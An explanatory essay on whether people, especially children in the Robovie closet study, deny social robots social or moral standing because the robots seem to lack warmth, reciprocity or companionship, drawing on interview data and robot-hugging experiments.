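# Do people deny robots social or moral standing because they lack warmth, reciprocity or companionship?

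## What would it mean to deny a robot social or moral standing?

Social robots are machines that talk, gesture, play games or keep people company. Psychologists ask whether people see these robots as potential friends and whether they think a robot can be wronged. People who have hugged or played with a robot sometimes complain that it was cold or stiff, or that it gave nothing back. It isn't obvious how these complaints bear on either question.

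In 2007, according to WNYC Studios' *I, Robovie*, ninety children in Seattle each met Robovie, a Japanese-built humanoid robot whose speech and movements were partly controlled by a hidden operator. Kahn, Kanda and colleagues' *Coding Manual for the "Robovie, You Need to Go into the Closet Now!" Study* (2010) quotes one child as saying of the hug that "it just seemed like you're hugging a pole or something". Poles are a stock example of things that nobody can wrong, and *Robovie, You'll Have to Go into the Closet Now* (2012), the same team's journal article on these children, lists telephone poles with rocks among the entities that have no moral standing. But the child was explaining why the hug wasn't enjoyable, and a person can dislike a hug and still think that the hugger deserves decent treatment. The comparison to a pole doesn't by itself establish that Robovie could be nobody's friend,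 or that shutting it in a closet is fine.

### Two kinds of standing

A person grants a robot social standing by regarding it as someone to relate to, such as a friend, playmate or confidant. A person grants it moral standing by thinking that others can wrong it and that its treatment matters for its own sake. Philosophers call a being that others can treat rightly or wrongly a moral patient. Banks (2021), in *From Warranty Voids to Uprising Advocacy*, distinguishes whether a robot can be a moral patient, which depends on its properties, whether it should be one, which is a matter of ethics, and whether people perceive it as one. Interviews and experiments measure only people's perceptions, so they could not establish that a robot such as Robovie can suffer, even if every child who met it thought so.

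Social and moral standing are often separate in ordinary life. A stranger's infant on a train is not a friend or confidant to the other passengers, but hurting it would still be a terrible wrong to it. Someone who can't stand her neighbour won't invite him to dinner, but she knows she may not lie about him to the police. A loved car, by contrast, can have social standing without moral standing. Its owner may name it, talk to it and grieve when it is scrapped, without thinking that the scrapyard has wronged it.

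The neighbour example also shows that someone can reject a robot as their own friend and still think it could be a friend to others. One child in the Robovie interviews ruled the robot out as a friend because it was slow and poor at conversation, but added that an elderly person might get on with it.

The children's answers contain both patterns. Kahn and colleagues sorted the ninety children into four clusters by their views of Robovie's mind, social standing and moral standing. Twenty-eight children scored high on the social questions (5.25 out of 6 on average) but middling on the moral ones (7.55 out of 14). Another eight had low to moderate social scores (2.88 on average) but high moral scores (10.31). Eight is a small group, and cluster analysis will find clusters in almost any data. Still, those eight children did not need to see Robovie as a companion to object to its treatment.

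Social standing need not involve a human-like mind either. In *Attitudes towards social robots (ASOR)*, Dobrosovestnova, Vetter and Weiss (2024) start from the idea of "sociomorphing", which holds that people can experience a robot as social without projecting human-like mental states onto it. They tested a questionnaire based on this idea with 202 people who watched videos of four robots, including a delivery robot, and found that the questionnaire had limitations.

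### Harm, wrong and ownership

Denying a robot moral standing means denying that it can be wronged, which is different from denying that it can be harmed. Hail can harm a car by damaging it without wronging anyone. Someone who secretly reads a friend's diary wrongs the friend, even if the friend never finds out and isn't harmed. A person can therefore agree that Robovie can break without granting it moral standing, or point out that being in the closet didn't scratch it without denying that standing.

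Robots usually have owners. Anyone who smashes a neighbour's robot dog has wronged the neighbour, and whether they have also wronged the dog is a separate question. Banks distinguishes direct consideration, which a being warrants because it has value of its own, from indirect consideration, which it warrants because of its value for something else.

Earlier research had trouble measuring moral standing. Melson and colleagues (2009) asked children about AIBO, a robot dog that sold for about $1,500, and counted 76% of them as granting it moral standing. But two of the five moral questions asked whether it would be OK to throw AIBO in the garbage or to destroy it. Kahn and colleagues later pointed out that a child might say no to both about an expensive computer, because destroying one is a waste.

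Putting Robovie in a closet avoids much of this, since a few minutes there cause no damage and no loss to the owner. The remaining grounds for objection are the unfinished game and the feelings Robovie professed in its scripted protest, when it called the closet dark and said it was scared. Kahn and colleagues also asked about an imaginary Earth without people, where aliens find robots like Robovie, so that no human's loss could explain an objection. Even this did not work perfectly. The coding manual includes a child who would spare Robovie from the aliens' crusher because, as the only thing left of human civilization, it would be "too valuable". The researchers coded this answer as concern for Robovie's welfare, in a subcategory for material value, though it sounds more like a reason to preserve a historical object.

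### Warmth and reciprocity

"Warmth" has two meanings in this field. Physical warmth is the temperature a person feels when touching the robot. Interpersonal warmth is the impression that a person or robot is kind, caring and well-disposed. A robot could have either kind without the other. One made of cold metal and plastic could still seem kind, as Robovie did to another of the Seattle children, who called it "nice and caring".

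Physical and emotional warmth are hardest to separate in a hug. The child who mentioned the pole also said that you couldn't really feel anything, which might mean only that Robovie was hard. Kahn and colleagues nevertheless classed the remark as an appeal to a lack of caring, alongside another child's complaint that the hug gave little of the warmth that a hug is supposed to exchange. That second complaint could be about either kind of warmth, and the word "exchange" makes it a complaint about reciprocity as well.

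Reciprocity means responding in kind, which can take several forms. In touch, it is hugging back or squeezing a hand that squeezes yours. In play, it is taking turns, as Robovie did in the guessing game I Spy. In cooperation, it is returning a favour or a bad turn, which researchers often study through bargaining games. Banks notes that such studies tend to treat fair dealing as strategy more than as morality. In affection, it is caring about someone who cares about you. One form can exist without another, since a chess program takes turns without feeling affection and a cat may be fond of its owner without ever returning a favour. Evidence that people dislike a robot that won't cooperate is therefore weak evidence about how they would judge a robot that cannot love them.

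### From a felt lack to a moral verdict

The idea that such complaints cost robots their standing can be set out as a chain:

felt lack → denial of social standing → denial of moral standing

A person feels that a robot lacks something, such as warmth, a returned hug or the prospect of company. The person first concludes that the robot is not someone to relate to, then infers from this that nobody can wrong it. The infant on the train shows that people don't always make the second inference, and the aunt is a reason to doubt that they always make the first.

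People may also deny a robot moral standing directly because they feel it lacks warmth, reciprocity or companionship. Someone could believe that a thing that gives nothing back is owed nothing, without considering whether it might be a friend. Kahn and colleagues recorded one child's view that it would be all right to crush Robovie because it "doesn't really have any outside relations or responsibilities to uphold". This comes close to a direct link, although the child was describing a lack of ties to the world at large, not a failure to be the child's own companion. The same child also said that Robovie had no real emotions and could not grasp what life and death are, so it is hard to know which belief led to the judgment.

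That added thought is the main rival explanation. Research on mind perception, which studies how people judge another being's mental capacities, commonly sorts those capacities into experience and agency. Experience is the capacity to feel, for example pain, fear or joy, and agency is the capacity to think, plan and control oneself. A robot that feels like a pole to people may also seem unable to feel anything itself. Several experiments suggest that people look for experience in a moral patient. If so, the missing warmth could matter only because people take it as a sign that the robot cannot feel.

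### Reasons and causes

The reason a person gives for denying a robot standing may differ from the actual cause. Someone can blame a robot's cold hug for a judgment they had made before meeting it. A robot's cold hand also sometimes makes people think less of it, though none of them mentions the hand.

Researchers use interviews to find out which reasons people cite. The interviewer asks for a verdict and then asks why, and researchers sort the answers to the second question, called justifications, into categories. This sorting takes judgment, so it needs a check. Kahn and colleagues had a second coder recode the answers of 24 children and measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when two coders agree completely. Kappa was .84 for the verdicts and .76 for the justifications.

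People cite a robot's lack of warmth as a reason for denying it moral standing only if they mention it when asked why they deny that standing. A child who mentions a pole when asked about hugging the robot, and twenty minutes later approves of putting it in the closet, has not connected the two. Even if children who disliked the hug were more often content with the closet, something else might explain both. Age could, since the 15-year-olds scored lower than the younger children on both the social questions (3.80 against 4.72) and the moral ones (5.60 against 8.59).

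Researchers need experiments to find out what causes people to deny a robot standing. To test warmth, they would randomly assign people to a robot with a warm body or the same robot with a cold one, keep everything else the same, and compare what people then say about wronging it. A difference would show that warmth has an effect, even if nobody cites it as a reason. It would not show that the effect passes through social standing, because a cold robot might also seem less sentient or put people in a worse mood. To tell these explanations apart, researchers have to measure the possible steps in between, such as social standing, perceived sentience and mood, separately.

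### The interview test

Kahn and colleagues count a child's judgment as moral only if the child says that the act is wrong, holds that it would be wrong even where custom allows it, and gives a reason that concerns welfare or fairness. They take these conditions from a tradition in developmental psychology that separates morality from convention.

The interviewer first asked whether it was all right or not all right to have put Robovie in the closet, and why. Later, the interviewer asked the children to suppose that people in a faraway country, "like New Guinea", put robots in closets all the time, and then asked whether it would be all right for a person there to do so. This question screens out children who were objecting to bad manners, since manners vary by country. The condition on reasons screens out, for instance, a child who minded the interrupted game because it would have been cool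 to see whether Robovie could guess the answer. A fitting reason would be that Robovie was scared, or that it never got its turn.

The test is strict. Of the ninety children, 54% disapproved of putting Robovie in the closet, but only 31% met all three conditions. For a person, 98% objected and 74% met the conditions. Presumably the remaining quarter did not think that people lack moral standing, but gave the wrong sort of reason, deferred to custom, or could not put the point into words. So a child who fails the test for Robovie has not necessarily denied it moral standing.

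The researchers' two broader scales, six questions on social standing and fourteen on moral standing, call for the same caution. Only answers that clearly affirmed the robot's standing scored a point. "In between", undecided and missing answers scored zero, just as a no did. The scales also overlap. One of the social questions was whether the child would feel a need to comfort Robovie if it said it was sad, which is partly a moral concern.

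### Rating scales and sacrifices

Studies with adults rely more on questionnaires. In *Perceived Moral Patiency of Social Robots*, Banks and Bowman (2023) developed a questionnaire to measure how far people think a robot deserves six kinds of moral consideration: care, fairness, loyalty, authority, purity and liberty. They also found that judgments about a robot in a particular situation are distinct from judgments about it in general, so someone who thinks robots deserve no moral consideration might still object to putting one in the closet.

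The eighteen items, which the HRI Scale Database's *Perceived Moral Patiency Scale (PMP)* (2024) lists in full, cover different kinds of treatment. One is that the robot "should be treated as an equal". Others are that it should be "engaged in conversation" and should have someone "who always has their back", which are close to saying that it should have company. No item is about hitting or breaking it. Anyone who sees no point in chatting with a robot will give it a lower moral patiency score for that reason alone, so if a study correlates the scale with friendship, some of the correlation will come from the wording of the items. Some researchers openly accept this overlap. *Perceptions of Moral Patiency Across Social Robot Morphologies* describes perceived moral patiency as a "social-moral status ascription".

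*Mixed evidence of a Moral Mind Heuristic in Zero-History HRI* (Banks, 2024) uses a different shortcut. In the first of its three studies, 422 people watched a video of a humanoid robot called Ray, and the measure of moral patiency was a single statement, "Ray can experience pain". This is quick to answer, but it makes experience part of the definition of moral standing, so it cannot help decide whether people base moral standing on experience or on something else.

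Researchers often measure warmth with the Robotic Social Attributes Scale, which Carpinella and colleagues published in 2017. People rate how closely eighteen words fit robots, six each for warmth, competence and discomfort. Carpinella and colleagues define warmth as whether another intends to help or harm, and competence as whether it is able to do so. The HRI Scale Database's *Robotic Social Attribute Scale (RoSAS)* (2024) lists the warmth words as happy, feeling, social, organic, compassionate and emotional. The database's reviewers judged that the final items do not capture the construct as Carpinella and colleagues defined it. "Feeling" and "emotional" come close to describing experience, so a high warmth score may mean that people think the robot is kind, or that they think it is sentient. "Responsive" and "interactive" count towards competence, so a robot that fails to respond in kind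 may score lower on competence rather than on warmth.

Other researchers test a robot's moral standing by asking whether people would sacrifice it. Sari Nijssen and colleagues gave people a dilemma in which they could sacrifice a robot to save anonymous humans. Radboud University's *What is the value of a robot life?* (2019) reports that people were less willing to do so when the robot was described as having thoughts, pain and emotions. This is a demanding test of moral standing, because people who would always sacrifice a robot to save a human might still think it possible to wrong the robot.

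In *Mind Perception of Robots Varies With Their Economic Versus Social Function*, Wang and Krumhuber (2018) asked 110 people online to imagine four robots and an electromagnetic shock from which they could shield only three. Participants rated how willing they were to sacrifice each robot, on a scale that went up to 7, rather than choosing one. Willingness was lowest, at 2.95, for a robot that promised great social support and companionship. But it was also fairly low, at 3.60, for a robot that promised large profits, compared with 5.45 for an unprofitable one, although participants expected the profitable and unprofitable robots to suffer about equally little. Reluctance to sacrifice a robot can therefore be reluctance to waste something useful.

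## What reasons did children give after hugging and playing with a robot?

The Robovie study is a good source of children's reasons because the children touched and played with the robot before the interview, and the interviewer kept asking them why. Kahn and colleagues recruited 30 children at each of three ages (9, 12 and 15), half of them girls, and gave each child a $20 gift certificate. Each child spent about 15 minutes with Robovie and then 50 minutes in an interview.

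### Fifteen minutes with Robovie

Robovie greeted the child by name, asked for a handshake and led the way to an aquarium of corals. It explained some of the corals and disagreed with the experimenter about where they had grown, until she gave in. On the way to a map, it asked the child to move a ball that blocked its path. When the experimenter left to fetch a clipboard, Robovie stood silent for a few seconds, then complimented the child's shoes but called them the wrong color, orange.

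Robovie and the child then played I Spy. Robovie gave the clues in the first round, then said it had had fun and asked for a hug. In the next round the child gave the clues. While Robovie was still guessing, a second experimenter walked in and told it to go into the closet. Robovie objected that this wasn't fair, because it had not had enough chances to guess. The experimenter replied that Robovie was just a robot. Robovie said this hurt its feelings, and they kept arguing until the closet doors closed.

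By the time the interview began, each child had heard an argument about whether anyone can wrong Robovie. Robovie had appealed to fairness, its hurt feelings and its fear of being alone in the dark, and the experimenter had appealed to the fact that it was a robot. Nobody had mentioned whether Robovie was warm or would make a good friend. Children could borrow from this argument when they later explained their verdicts, so it would be a mistake to read much into the reasons they left out.

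The hidden operator kept the sessions nearly identical and let Robovie do things that it could not do by itself. Most of the children didn't suspect that there was an operator. When the interviewer said near the end that another child thought a person at a nearby computer was controlling Robovie, 81% disagreed. Their answers are therefore about a robot more capable than the real one. In a later dissertation, *Children's Conceptions of the Moral Standing of a Humanoid Robot*, Shen (2015) had children watch a person harm a humanoid that was already on sale.

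The children did nearly everything Robovie asked. Of the ninety, 97% shook its hand, 94% hugged it, and 71% bent at the waist or knees to fit. This is not strong evidence that they saw Robovie as a social being, since the robot had asked politely and an adult was there to give directions if needed. Only 13% adjusted themselves during the hug, such as by moving closer. Few protested about the closet. A little over half looked at the first experimenter, whom Kahn and colleagues had told to look slightly surprised and give no guidance. Hardly any of them spoke, though one child told the second experimenter that Robovie was "not just a robot".

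### What the children granted it

Most of the children were friendly about Robovie in the interview too. Of those interviewed, 77% said it could be their friend, and 84% thought they might like to spend time with it if they were lonely. Fewer would trust it with a secret (57%) or might go to it for comfort when sad (55%). Yet 81% felt that they would need to comfort Robovie if it said that it was sad. At least a quarter of the children, then, would comfort a robot that they would not clearly turn to for comfort themselves, so their kindness did not depend on getting any back.

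Children's moral judgments depended heavily on the question. More children objected to stopping Robovie's turn (73%) than to putting the robot in the closet (54%), and 88% agreed with Robovie that cutting it off was unfair. All the children approved of putting a broom in the closet.

Only 14% of the children said that a person cannot own Robovie, and 11% that a person cannot sell it. A third would let it vote in a presidential election, and 42% would pay it for teaching all day. But in the story about aliens on an Earth without people, 63% objected to the aliens selling Robovie and 79% to their crushing it. Ownership may explain part of the difference, since one child pointed out that the aliens "don't really own him". A child who says that a person can sell Robovie may just be describing how people treat robots, and may still think that people can wrong a robot.

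Kahn and colleagues did not report how many children gave each combination of answers, but we can work out some minimums from the percentages for each age group. About 69 children said that Robovie could be their friend and about 49 objected to putting it in the closet, so at least 20 thought it could be a friend but did not clearly object to shutting it away. About 79 agreed that cutting off Robovie's turn was unfair, so at least ten of them had not clearly said that it could be their friend. Agreeing was a fairly weak commitment, because the interviewer read out Robovie's own complaint and asked whether the child agreed with it.

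The 15-year-olds were the most sceptical on almost every question. Among them, 60% thought Robovie could be their friend, against 83% of the 9-year-olds and 87% of the 12-year-olds. Only 37% objected to the closet, against 57% and 70%, and 57% objected to the crusher, against 87% and 93%. Fewer of them thought that Robovie had feelings (43%, against 67% and 70%). But they were about as likely as the 9-year-olds to say that they might go to it for comfort (52%, against 53%). The study included no adults, so we can't tell from it whether scepticism keeps growing with age or peaks in adolescence. And because the older children doubted both Robovie's friendship and its feelings, we can't tell from the age differences which doubt made them more relaxed about the closet.

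### Which answers came with a reason

The interviewer asked about the closet first, the hug and friendship later, and the alien story near the end. Coders classified the answers to a follow-up "why" for only some of the questions, including those about the closet, the interrupted turn, the handshake, the hug, voting, pay and the aliens.

Kahn and colleagues' coders recorded whether each child said that Robovie could be a friend, but not why. Unfortunately, no other question was more directly about social standing. About 23% of the children did not clearly say yes, and the published results don't show how many of them were bothered by a lack of warmth, a lack of conversation, or something else.

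Kahn and colleagues published children's reasons for objecting to putting Robovie in the closet, but not the reasons of children who saw nothing wrong with it, which matter most here. Half of the justifications for keeping Robovie out concerned its welfare and 35% concerned fairness. For a person, welfare came up about as often (55%) but fairness much less (10%), perhaps because Robovie, unlike the imaginary person, had just complained about an unfinished game.

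The 2010 coding manual gives examples of the children's reasons but no counts, and the team does not seem to have published any elsewhere. The examples can show that a child reasoned in a certain way, but not that many did. Even a full count would have undercounted complaints, because Kahn and colleagues told coders to record only the credit when a child both credited Robovie with a quality and denied it, as in saying that it can talk but can't really communicate.

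The manual sorts social complaints ("social negation") into a general category and four specific ones: communication, affective relations, play and companionship. Affective relations, the category closest to interpersonal warmth, means being caring, nice, loving or thoughtful.

### Complaints about the hug

Both examples under affective relations, the comparison to a pole and the complaint about missing warmth, are answers to whether the child had liked hugging Robovie. Both children also found the hug awkward and Robovie too short. Neither remark came with a judgment about friendship or about putting Robovie in the closet.

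Readers also can't look up what these two children said about the closet, because Kahn and colleagues number the children when quoting what they said to Robovie, but almost never when quoting the interviews. The child who mentioned the pole may have thought it was cruel to put Robovie in the closet.

Other objections to the hug had little to do with warmth of either kind. Children complained that Robovie was slow or had only just met them. One child thought it made no sense to hug somebody in the middle of a game. Another hugged friends but not computers, and counted Robovie as a computer. The coders classified that answer as a matter of convention, though it sounds at least as much like a denial that Robovie was a friend. One child, who gave a neutral verdict, was both bothered and fascinated that a robot would act as though it had feelings, so a warmer hug might have bothered that child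 more.

Some children felt the affection or closeness that others had found missing from the hug. One felt that Robovie cared about them. Another was happy because the hug meant that Robovie liked them, but was impatient to get on with the game. Two said that the hug had brought them closer to the robot. One of them enjoyed it and thought it worked "just like you do with a human". The other still didn't like it, because connections between humans matter more than connections with machines. All of these children had hugged the same hard body, so its hardness alone did not determine whether a child felt any warmth.

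The hug also affected Nathan Freier, one of the researchers. He often played the experimenter who interrupts the game, and he estimated in an interview with WNYC Studios that he had put Robovie in the closet in front of about 45 children. Freier had operated the robot himself and knew that it had no feelings, but rehearsing the hug over and over left him feeling connected to it. He recalled that having to be the bad guy each time "played with my mind a little bit". This is one man's memory, a decade later, of what had upset him, but it suggests that physical closeness can make mistreating a robot uncomfortable even for someone who is sure that the robot doesn't mind.

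### Talk, play and company

The manual's examples about communication come from answers to several different questions. When asked about friendship, one child said they needed "more flowing conversation" and thought that an elderly person might get on with Robovie. This is the manual's clearest case of a child denying Robovie social standing because of what it failed to give back.

Another child, asked about voting, thought Robovie shouldn't vote yet because it doesn't interact with people as a human does. It doesn't go to school or get out into the world, so it would hear only what people said in the office or at home. This child does count a lack of social contact against giving Robovie a right, but the worry seems to be that Robovie would be an ill-informed voter. That worry needn't count against its moral standing, since plenty of people who oppose letting ten-year-olds vote think a ten-year-old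 can be wronged.

A third child said that being with Robovie hadn't felt like interacting with another person, and added, "I couldn't attach to that." Kahn and colleagues list this remark under both communication and companionship, but don't include the question the child was answering. The remark reads most like an answer about the hug or the handshake, and in it the child doesn't say how anyone should treat Robovie.

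The category for complaints about play has no example. This may only reflect how the researchers built the system, which matches each kind of complaint with a kind of praise and has no examples for several of the complaints. The complaint would also have been odd, because Robovie had just played I Spy. Children did mention play in Robovie's favor. One said that in a game "you have your turn, they have theirs", and that it is no longer fun if somebody stops the game and denies another player a fair turn. This child saw taking turns as a reason to let Robovie finish.

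In a final remark under companionship, a child gave a lack of relationships as a reason for allowing something. The child said it "would be ok" because "they're not exactly living" and are not out doing things with their friends. It isn't clear who "they" are. The child might mean robots in New Guinea, which the interviewer had asked about, but the coders had instructions not to classify reasons given for that answer. The child might also mean "the robots" in the interviewer's question about whether the aliens could sell them, or might mean brooms. Another child clearly meant brooms, and said that putting one in the closet would be all right because brooms "can't really interact with people that well".

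In the broom remark, a child infers that it is all right to shut a broom away because it can't interact with people. This is the kind of reasoning in question, but here it is applied to an object that nobody thinks can be wronged anyway. The manual has no equally clear example of a child reasoning this way about Robovie in the closet.

The closest case is the child who approved of crushing Robovie partly because it lacks "outside relations". Kahn and colleagues classified this reason as a lack of concern for welfare, so a count of the companionship category would not include it.

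Some children also mentioned Robovie's lack of family when the interviewer asked whether it should be paid. One said no, because Robovie "doesn't have a family to support" and its builders look after it. Another pointed out that Robovie has no family or house and doesn't have to eat, but said they would pay a future robot that could not get what it needed without money. These children were considering whether Robovie had any use for a wage, but it would still be wrong to hurt a person who had no family to support.

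Several children gave Robovie's need for company as a reason to protect it. One objected to something because Robovie "needs to interact with people", and another because it would probably be lonely. Both remarks fit the question about leaving it in a warehouse for years. When the aliens wanted to sell Robovie, one child objected that it might have become attached to the aliens who first had it. These reasons don't depend on Robovie being good company, since a robot that was a poor friend could still be lonely, if a robot can be lonely at all.

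### Missing feelings and mere machinery

In the manual's examples, children who thought some treatment of Robovie was all right mostly cited what Robovie is or what it can feel. One child said it doesn't care about being in the closet, because people programmed everything into it and it has no real emotions or will. Another had no moral objection to trading a robot, since "you're not hurting anyone with real feelings". Another found the treatment acceptable because Robovie "only has wires" and so wouldn't feel it. On the sale to other aliens, one child said Robovie has no will, emotions, mind or soul and is "just like a big glob" of metal.

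Kahn and colleagues give many more examples of this sort than of the sort about friends and relations. This doesn't show that children gave such reasons more often, because the researchers chose examples to illustrate their categories and had more categories for minds and machines than for social life. But these reasons connect much more plainly to the verdict. Saying that Robovie doesn't mind the closet explains why the closet is all right, whereas saying that Robovie has no friends leaves out a step. The missing step could well be that nobody will miss Robovie, or that Robovie can't have friends because it can't feel.

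Some children denied robots standing for reasons other than a lack of feelings. One child would not treat robots as people "even if the robot does have feelings". Another thought that robots should do as people tell them, and go in the closet when told to. By contrast, one child believed that Robovie had no real feelings but still concluded that forcing it into the closet wouldn't really be all right, because it seemed to have feelings and seemed like a person.

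Robovie's lack of feelings also made one child doubt it as a companion. Apparently asked about going to Robovie for comfort, the child would hesitate because it "can't really feel" and can't express emotions very well. The coders classified the remark under mental states, but it is also a complaint about reciprocity in affection, because the child wanted someone who could sense how they felt and respond. If children usually reason this way, they first doubt that the robot has feelings, and both the social and the moral doubts could follow from that.

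### The four groups of children

The cluster analysis gives some idea of how individual children combined social and moral answers. Kahn and colleagues scored each child on social, moral and mental scales. The mental scale covered four questions, which were whether Robovie was intelligent, was interested in the aquarium, could be sad, and had feelings. The group names in this table are descriptive labels for the four numbered clusters.

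| Group | Children | Mental score (of 4) | Social score (of 6) | Moral score (of 14) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster 1: generous | 29 | 3.90 | 5.45 | 11.43 |
| Cluster 2: friendly | 28 | 3.39 | 5.25 | 7.55 |
| Cluster 3: sceptical | 25 | 1.04 | 2.76 | 2.32 |
| Cluster 4: protective | 8 | 1.63 | 2.88 | 10.31 |

The sceptical and protective groups had almost the same social scores (2.76 and 2.88) but very different moral scores (2.32 and 10.31). Thinking poorly of Robovie as company was therefore not enough to make children deny that anyone can wrong it. The eight protective children believed in Robovie's mind only a little more than the sceptics did, so perceived feelings don't obviously explain their answers either. Half of the eight were 15, so this view wasn't limited to the younger children.

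However, low social and low moral scores usually went together. Of the 33 children in the two groups with low social scores, 25 were in the sceptical group. Both groups with high social scores had at least middling moral scores, so no group saw Robovie as good company but thought any treatment of it was acceptable. A habit of saying yes to the interviewer can't explain this, because children earned social points by saying yes but earned most of their moral points by saying that something was not all right.

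This pattern fits the idea that children protect Robovie because they see it as a friend, but it also fits the idea that they protect it because they think it has feelings. The generous and friendly groups believed in both Robovie's mind and its friendship, while the sceptics doubted both. Because the mental and social scores rise and fall together, averages for four groups can't separate the two explanations.

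Another problem with the gap between the sceptical and protective groups is that the researchers formed the groups from the same answers that the table summarises. They started with each child separately and kept merging the most similar children and groups, using 24 questions about Robovie's mind, social standing and moral standing. Fourteen of the 24 were moral questions, so the moral answers had the most influence on the grouping. A method like this tends to separate children with very different moral scores, so it would be circular to treat the size of the gap as a discovery or to run a significance test on it.

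Some children did protect Robovie on most of the moral questions while giving it few social points, and the grouping did not create those answers. It is harder to say how many children did this, because the group averages don't show each child's scores. Social scores varied a good deal within the protective group, with a standard deviation of 1.89 on a six-point scale, so one or two of the eight may have found Robovie quite good company. The lack of a friendly but unprotective cluster also doesn't mean there were no such children. At least 20 called Robovie a possible friend and did not clearly object to the closet.

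A better test would compare children who held the same view of Robovie's mind, to see whether those who saw it as less of a friend also gave it less moral protection. Kahn and colleagues had the answers needed for this comparison but did not publish one.

### Were the children pretending?

All of this assumes that the children meant what they said. In a 2008 keynote address, the psychologist Herbert Clark argued that people who treat robots as social beings are engaging in a kind of play. We get caught up in the story of King Lear, but we don't tell the actor he was foolish to doubt his youngest daughter. Similarly, a child might comfort Robovie, or object to it being put in the closet, as part of a game that both the child and the researchers understand.

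Kahn and colleagues gave three replies. First, the children largely kept their views throughout the session, including an interview in which the interviewer sometimes challenged them. Second, the children's behavior was consistent with what they said. Third, Rachel Severson, a member of the team, had asked 7- and 10-year-olds directly about a robot dinosaur called Pleo. If a child said that Pleo could feel a touch, she asked whether they had to pretend that it could. Children admitted to pretending about things such as a stuffed dog, but those who credited Pleo with social and moral qualities said they were not pretending.

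The first two replies are not very strong, because children can keep up a game for an hour and a good pretender's words and actions match. The Pleo study is a much more direct answer to the objection, though it involved a different robot and mostly younger children. In the Robovie study, 81% of the children rejected the suggestion that someone at a computer was controlling the robot, which also helps answer the objection.

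Kahn and colleagues also considered a subtler kind of pretence, in which someone talks for years about a robot's moral standing without believing in it, as a minister might preach God's love every Sunday while privately doubting it. They could not rule this out but doubted that it would happen often.

Clark later developed his view with Kerstin Fischer, using the Robovie interviews as evidence. In *Social robots as depictions of social agents*, Clark and Fischer (2022) compare a robot to a hand puppet or a ventriloquist's dummy. They argue that "Robovie" can mean the machine, the machine seen as a depiction, or the character that it depicts. This would explain why 60% of the children said that Robovie has feelings, meaning the character, while 89%, by Clark and Fischer's count, said that a person can sell it, meaning the machine.

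The 89% is a little too high, because it counts everyone who did not clearly say no. More importantly, the two answers don't contradict each other. People buy and sell dogs, and hardly anyone concludes that dogs have no feelings. A child could think of Robovie in much the same way without pretending. In *The second-order problem of other minds*, Friedman and Tasimi (2023) similarly suggest that people may see robots as real social agents, but with more limited abilities and moral rights than humans.

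The doubt about what children mean is harder to dismiss for their reasons than for their verdicts. Rueben (2023), in *Meta-cognition about social robots could be difficult*, points out that people may not reflect on how they think about a robot until an interviewer asks. Some may take the question as an invitation to play along, and others may answer about the mechanism. A child might not know which they are doing. If so, "he was scared" and "he's just a machine" would be less reliable reports of why the child reached a verdict, even if the verdict was sincere.

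Pretence would distort the complaints less than the other answers. A child who is playing along has a motive to say that Robovie is nice, or scared, or a friend, but much less of one to say that it is like a pole. So if some of the children were pretending, the 77% who accepted Robovie as a friend and the 54% who objected to the closet are more likely to be too high than too low. Most of the complaints would still be sincere, but they might be about the machine rather than the character. The child who said that hugging Robovie was like hugging a pole could have been describing the metal body accurately while still thinking that the character who asked for the hug was scared of the dark.

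## Does a cold, hard or unresponsive hug make a robot seem less social?

Robovie had only one body, so we can't tell from the remark about the pole whether a softer robot would have seemed more like a friend. Alexis Block and Katherine Kuchenbecker varied both the robot's body and its hug in an experiment published in 2019, with 30 adults at the University of Pennsylvania. They used a PR2, a bulky two-armed robot with a hard metal exterior.

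### Hard, soft and heated bodies

After a few practice hugs, each person hugged the PR2 twelve times. For the first three hugs, Block and Kuchenbecker changed only the robot's body. The robot kept its bare metal exterior (hard-cold), wore foam, cotton and fluffy purple polyester (soft-cold), or wore the same outfit with heating elements hidden inside (soft-warm). They randomized the order and kept the movements the same. Each time, the robot asked for a hug, closed its arms, held on for three seconds and let go. After each hug, people rated how safe, social and caring the robot seemed, and how happy and comfortable the hug had made them.

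The robot wore the heated outfit for the other nine hugs, and the researchers varied how tightly it hugged and when it let go. In the results table, F is the ratio of the variation in ratings between conditions to the leftover variation, and p is the chance of differences at least that large if the conditions had no effect. "None" means no significant difference.

| Rating | Body | Length of hug | Tightness |
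|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | F(2,58) = 5.28, p = .0078 | None | None |
| Social | None | F(2,58) = 16.057, p < .005 | None |
| Caring | None | F(2,58) = 19.492, p < .005 | None |
| Happy | None | F(2,58) = 8.554, p < .005 | None |
| Comfortable | F(2,58) = 3.17, p = .049 | F(2,58) = 7.701, p < .005 | None |

Padding made the robot seem safer, with or without heat, and people found the heated, padded robot more comfortable to hug than the bare one. Four of the thirty people balked at the bare metal, saying it didn't look very comfortable. But on average, the robot did not seem significantly more or less social or caring whether it was bare, padded, or padded and heated.

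Heat had even less effect. The two padded bodies looked alike, so comparing them isolates temperature, and they did not differ significantly on any of the five ratings. Block and Kuchenbecker still conclude that people prefer a warm robot, partly because seven people wrote that the warmth made the hugs more enjoyable. This is decent evidence that some people liked the heat, but it doesn't show that heat made the robot seem kinder. The result for comfort is also fragile, because its p-value was .049 and a standard correction for testing five ratings would lower the threshold for significance from .05 to .01.

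Block and Kuchenbecker did not test a hard, warm robot, because the heating elements would have softened the body a little and revealed what they were studying. So we can't tell whether heat would improve a hug from a robot as hard as Robovie. We also can't tell what made the heated robot more comfortable than the bare one, since they differed in softness, temperature and appearance.

The participants were unusual too. Of the 30, 23 were engineering students, seven were faculty or staff, and 25 had a technical background. Engineers know that the warmth comes from a heating pad, and they may be less inclined than children to take a warm chest as a sign of a warm character. The participants had also volunteered knowing that the study was about hugging a robot, so people who find the idea repellent probably stayed away. Thirty people are also too few to rule out a small effect of the robot's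 body on how social it seemed.

### From warm skin to a warm character

Park and Lee (2013), in *I am a warm robot*, did find that a dinosaur robot's skin temperature significantly affected how people perceived it, and that people found it more sociable when it was warmer. Each participant interacted with the robot when it was warm, at an intermediate temperature or cool, or did not interact with it. Social presence, which is roughly the sense of being with another social being, partly accounted for several of the effects. This is what we would expect if warmth first makes a robot seem like company and people then judge it more favourably in other ways. However, Park and Lee varied only the temperature, so something else that rises with social presence, such as enjoyment, could be responsible.

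In *Can you hold my hand?* (2012), Nie and colleagues had 39 people watch a horror film clip while holding a robot's warm hand, its cold hand or no hand. Their results suggest that physical warmth and handholding increase feelings of friendship and trust towards the robot. But each group had only about 13 people, so the experiment could reliably detect only very large differences, of more than a standard deviation. Small experiments that find a significant effect also tend to overestimate its size. Nie and colleagues warn that a handclasp from a mechanical-looking robot can backfire, because people expect it to feel human and it doesn't.

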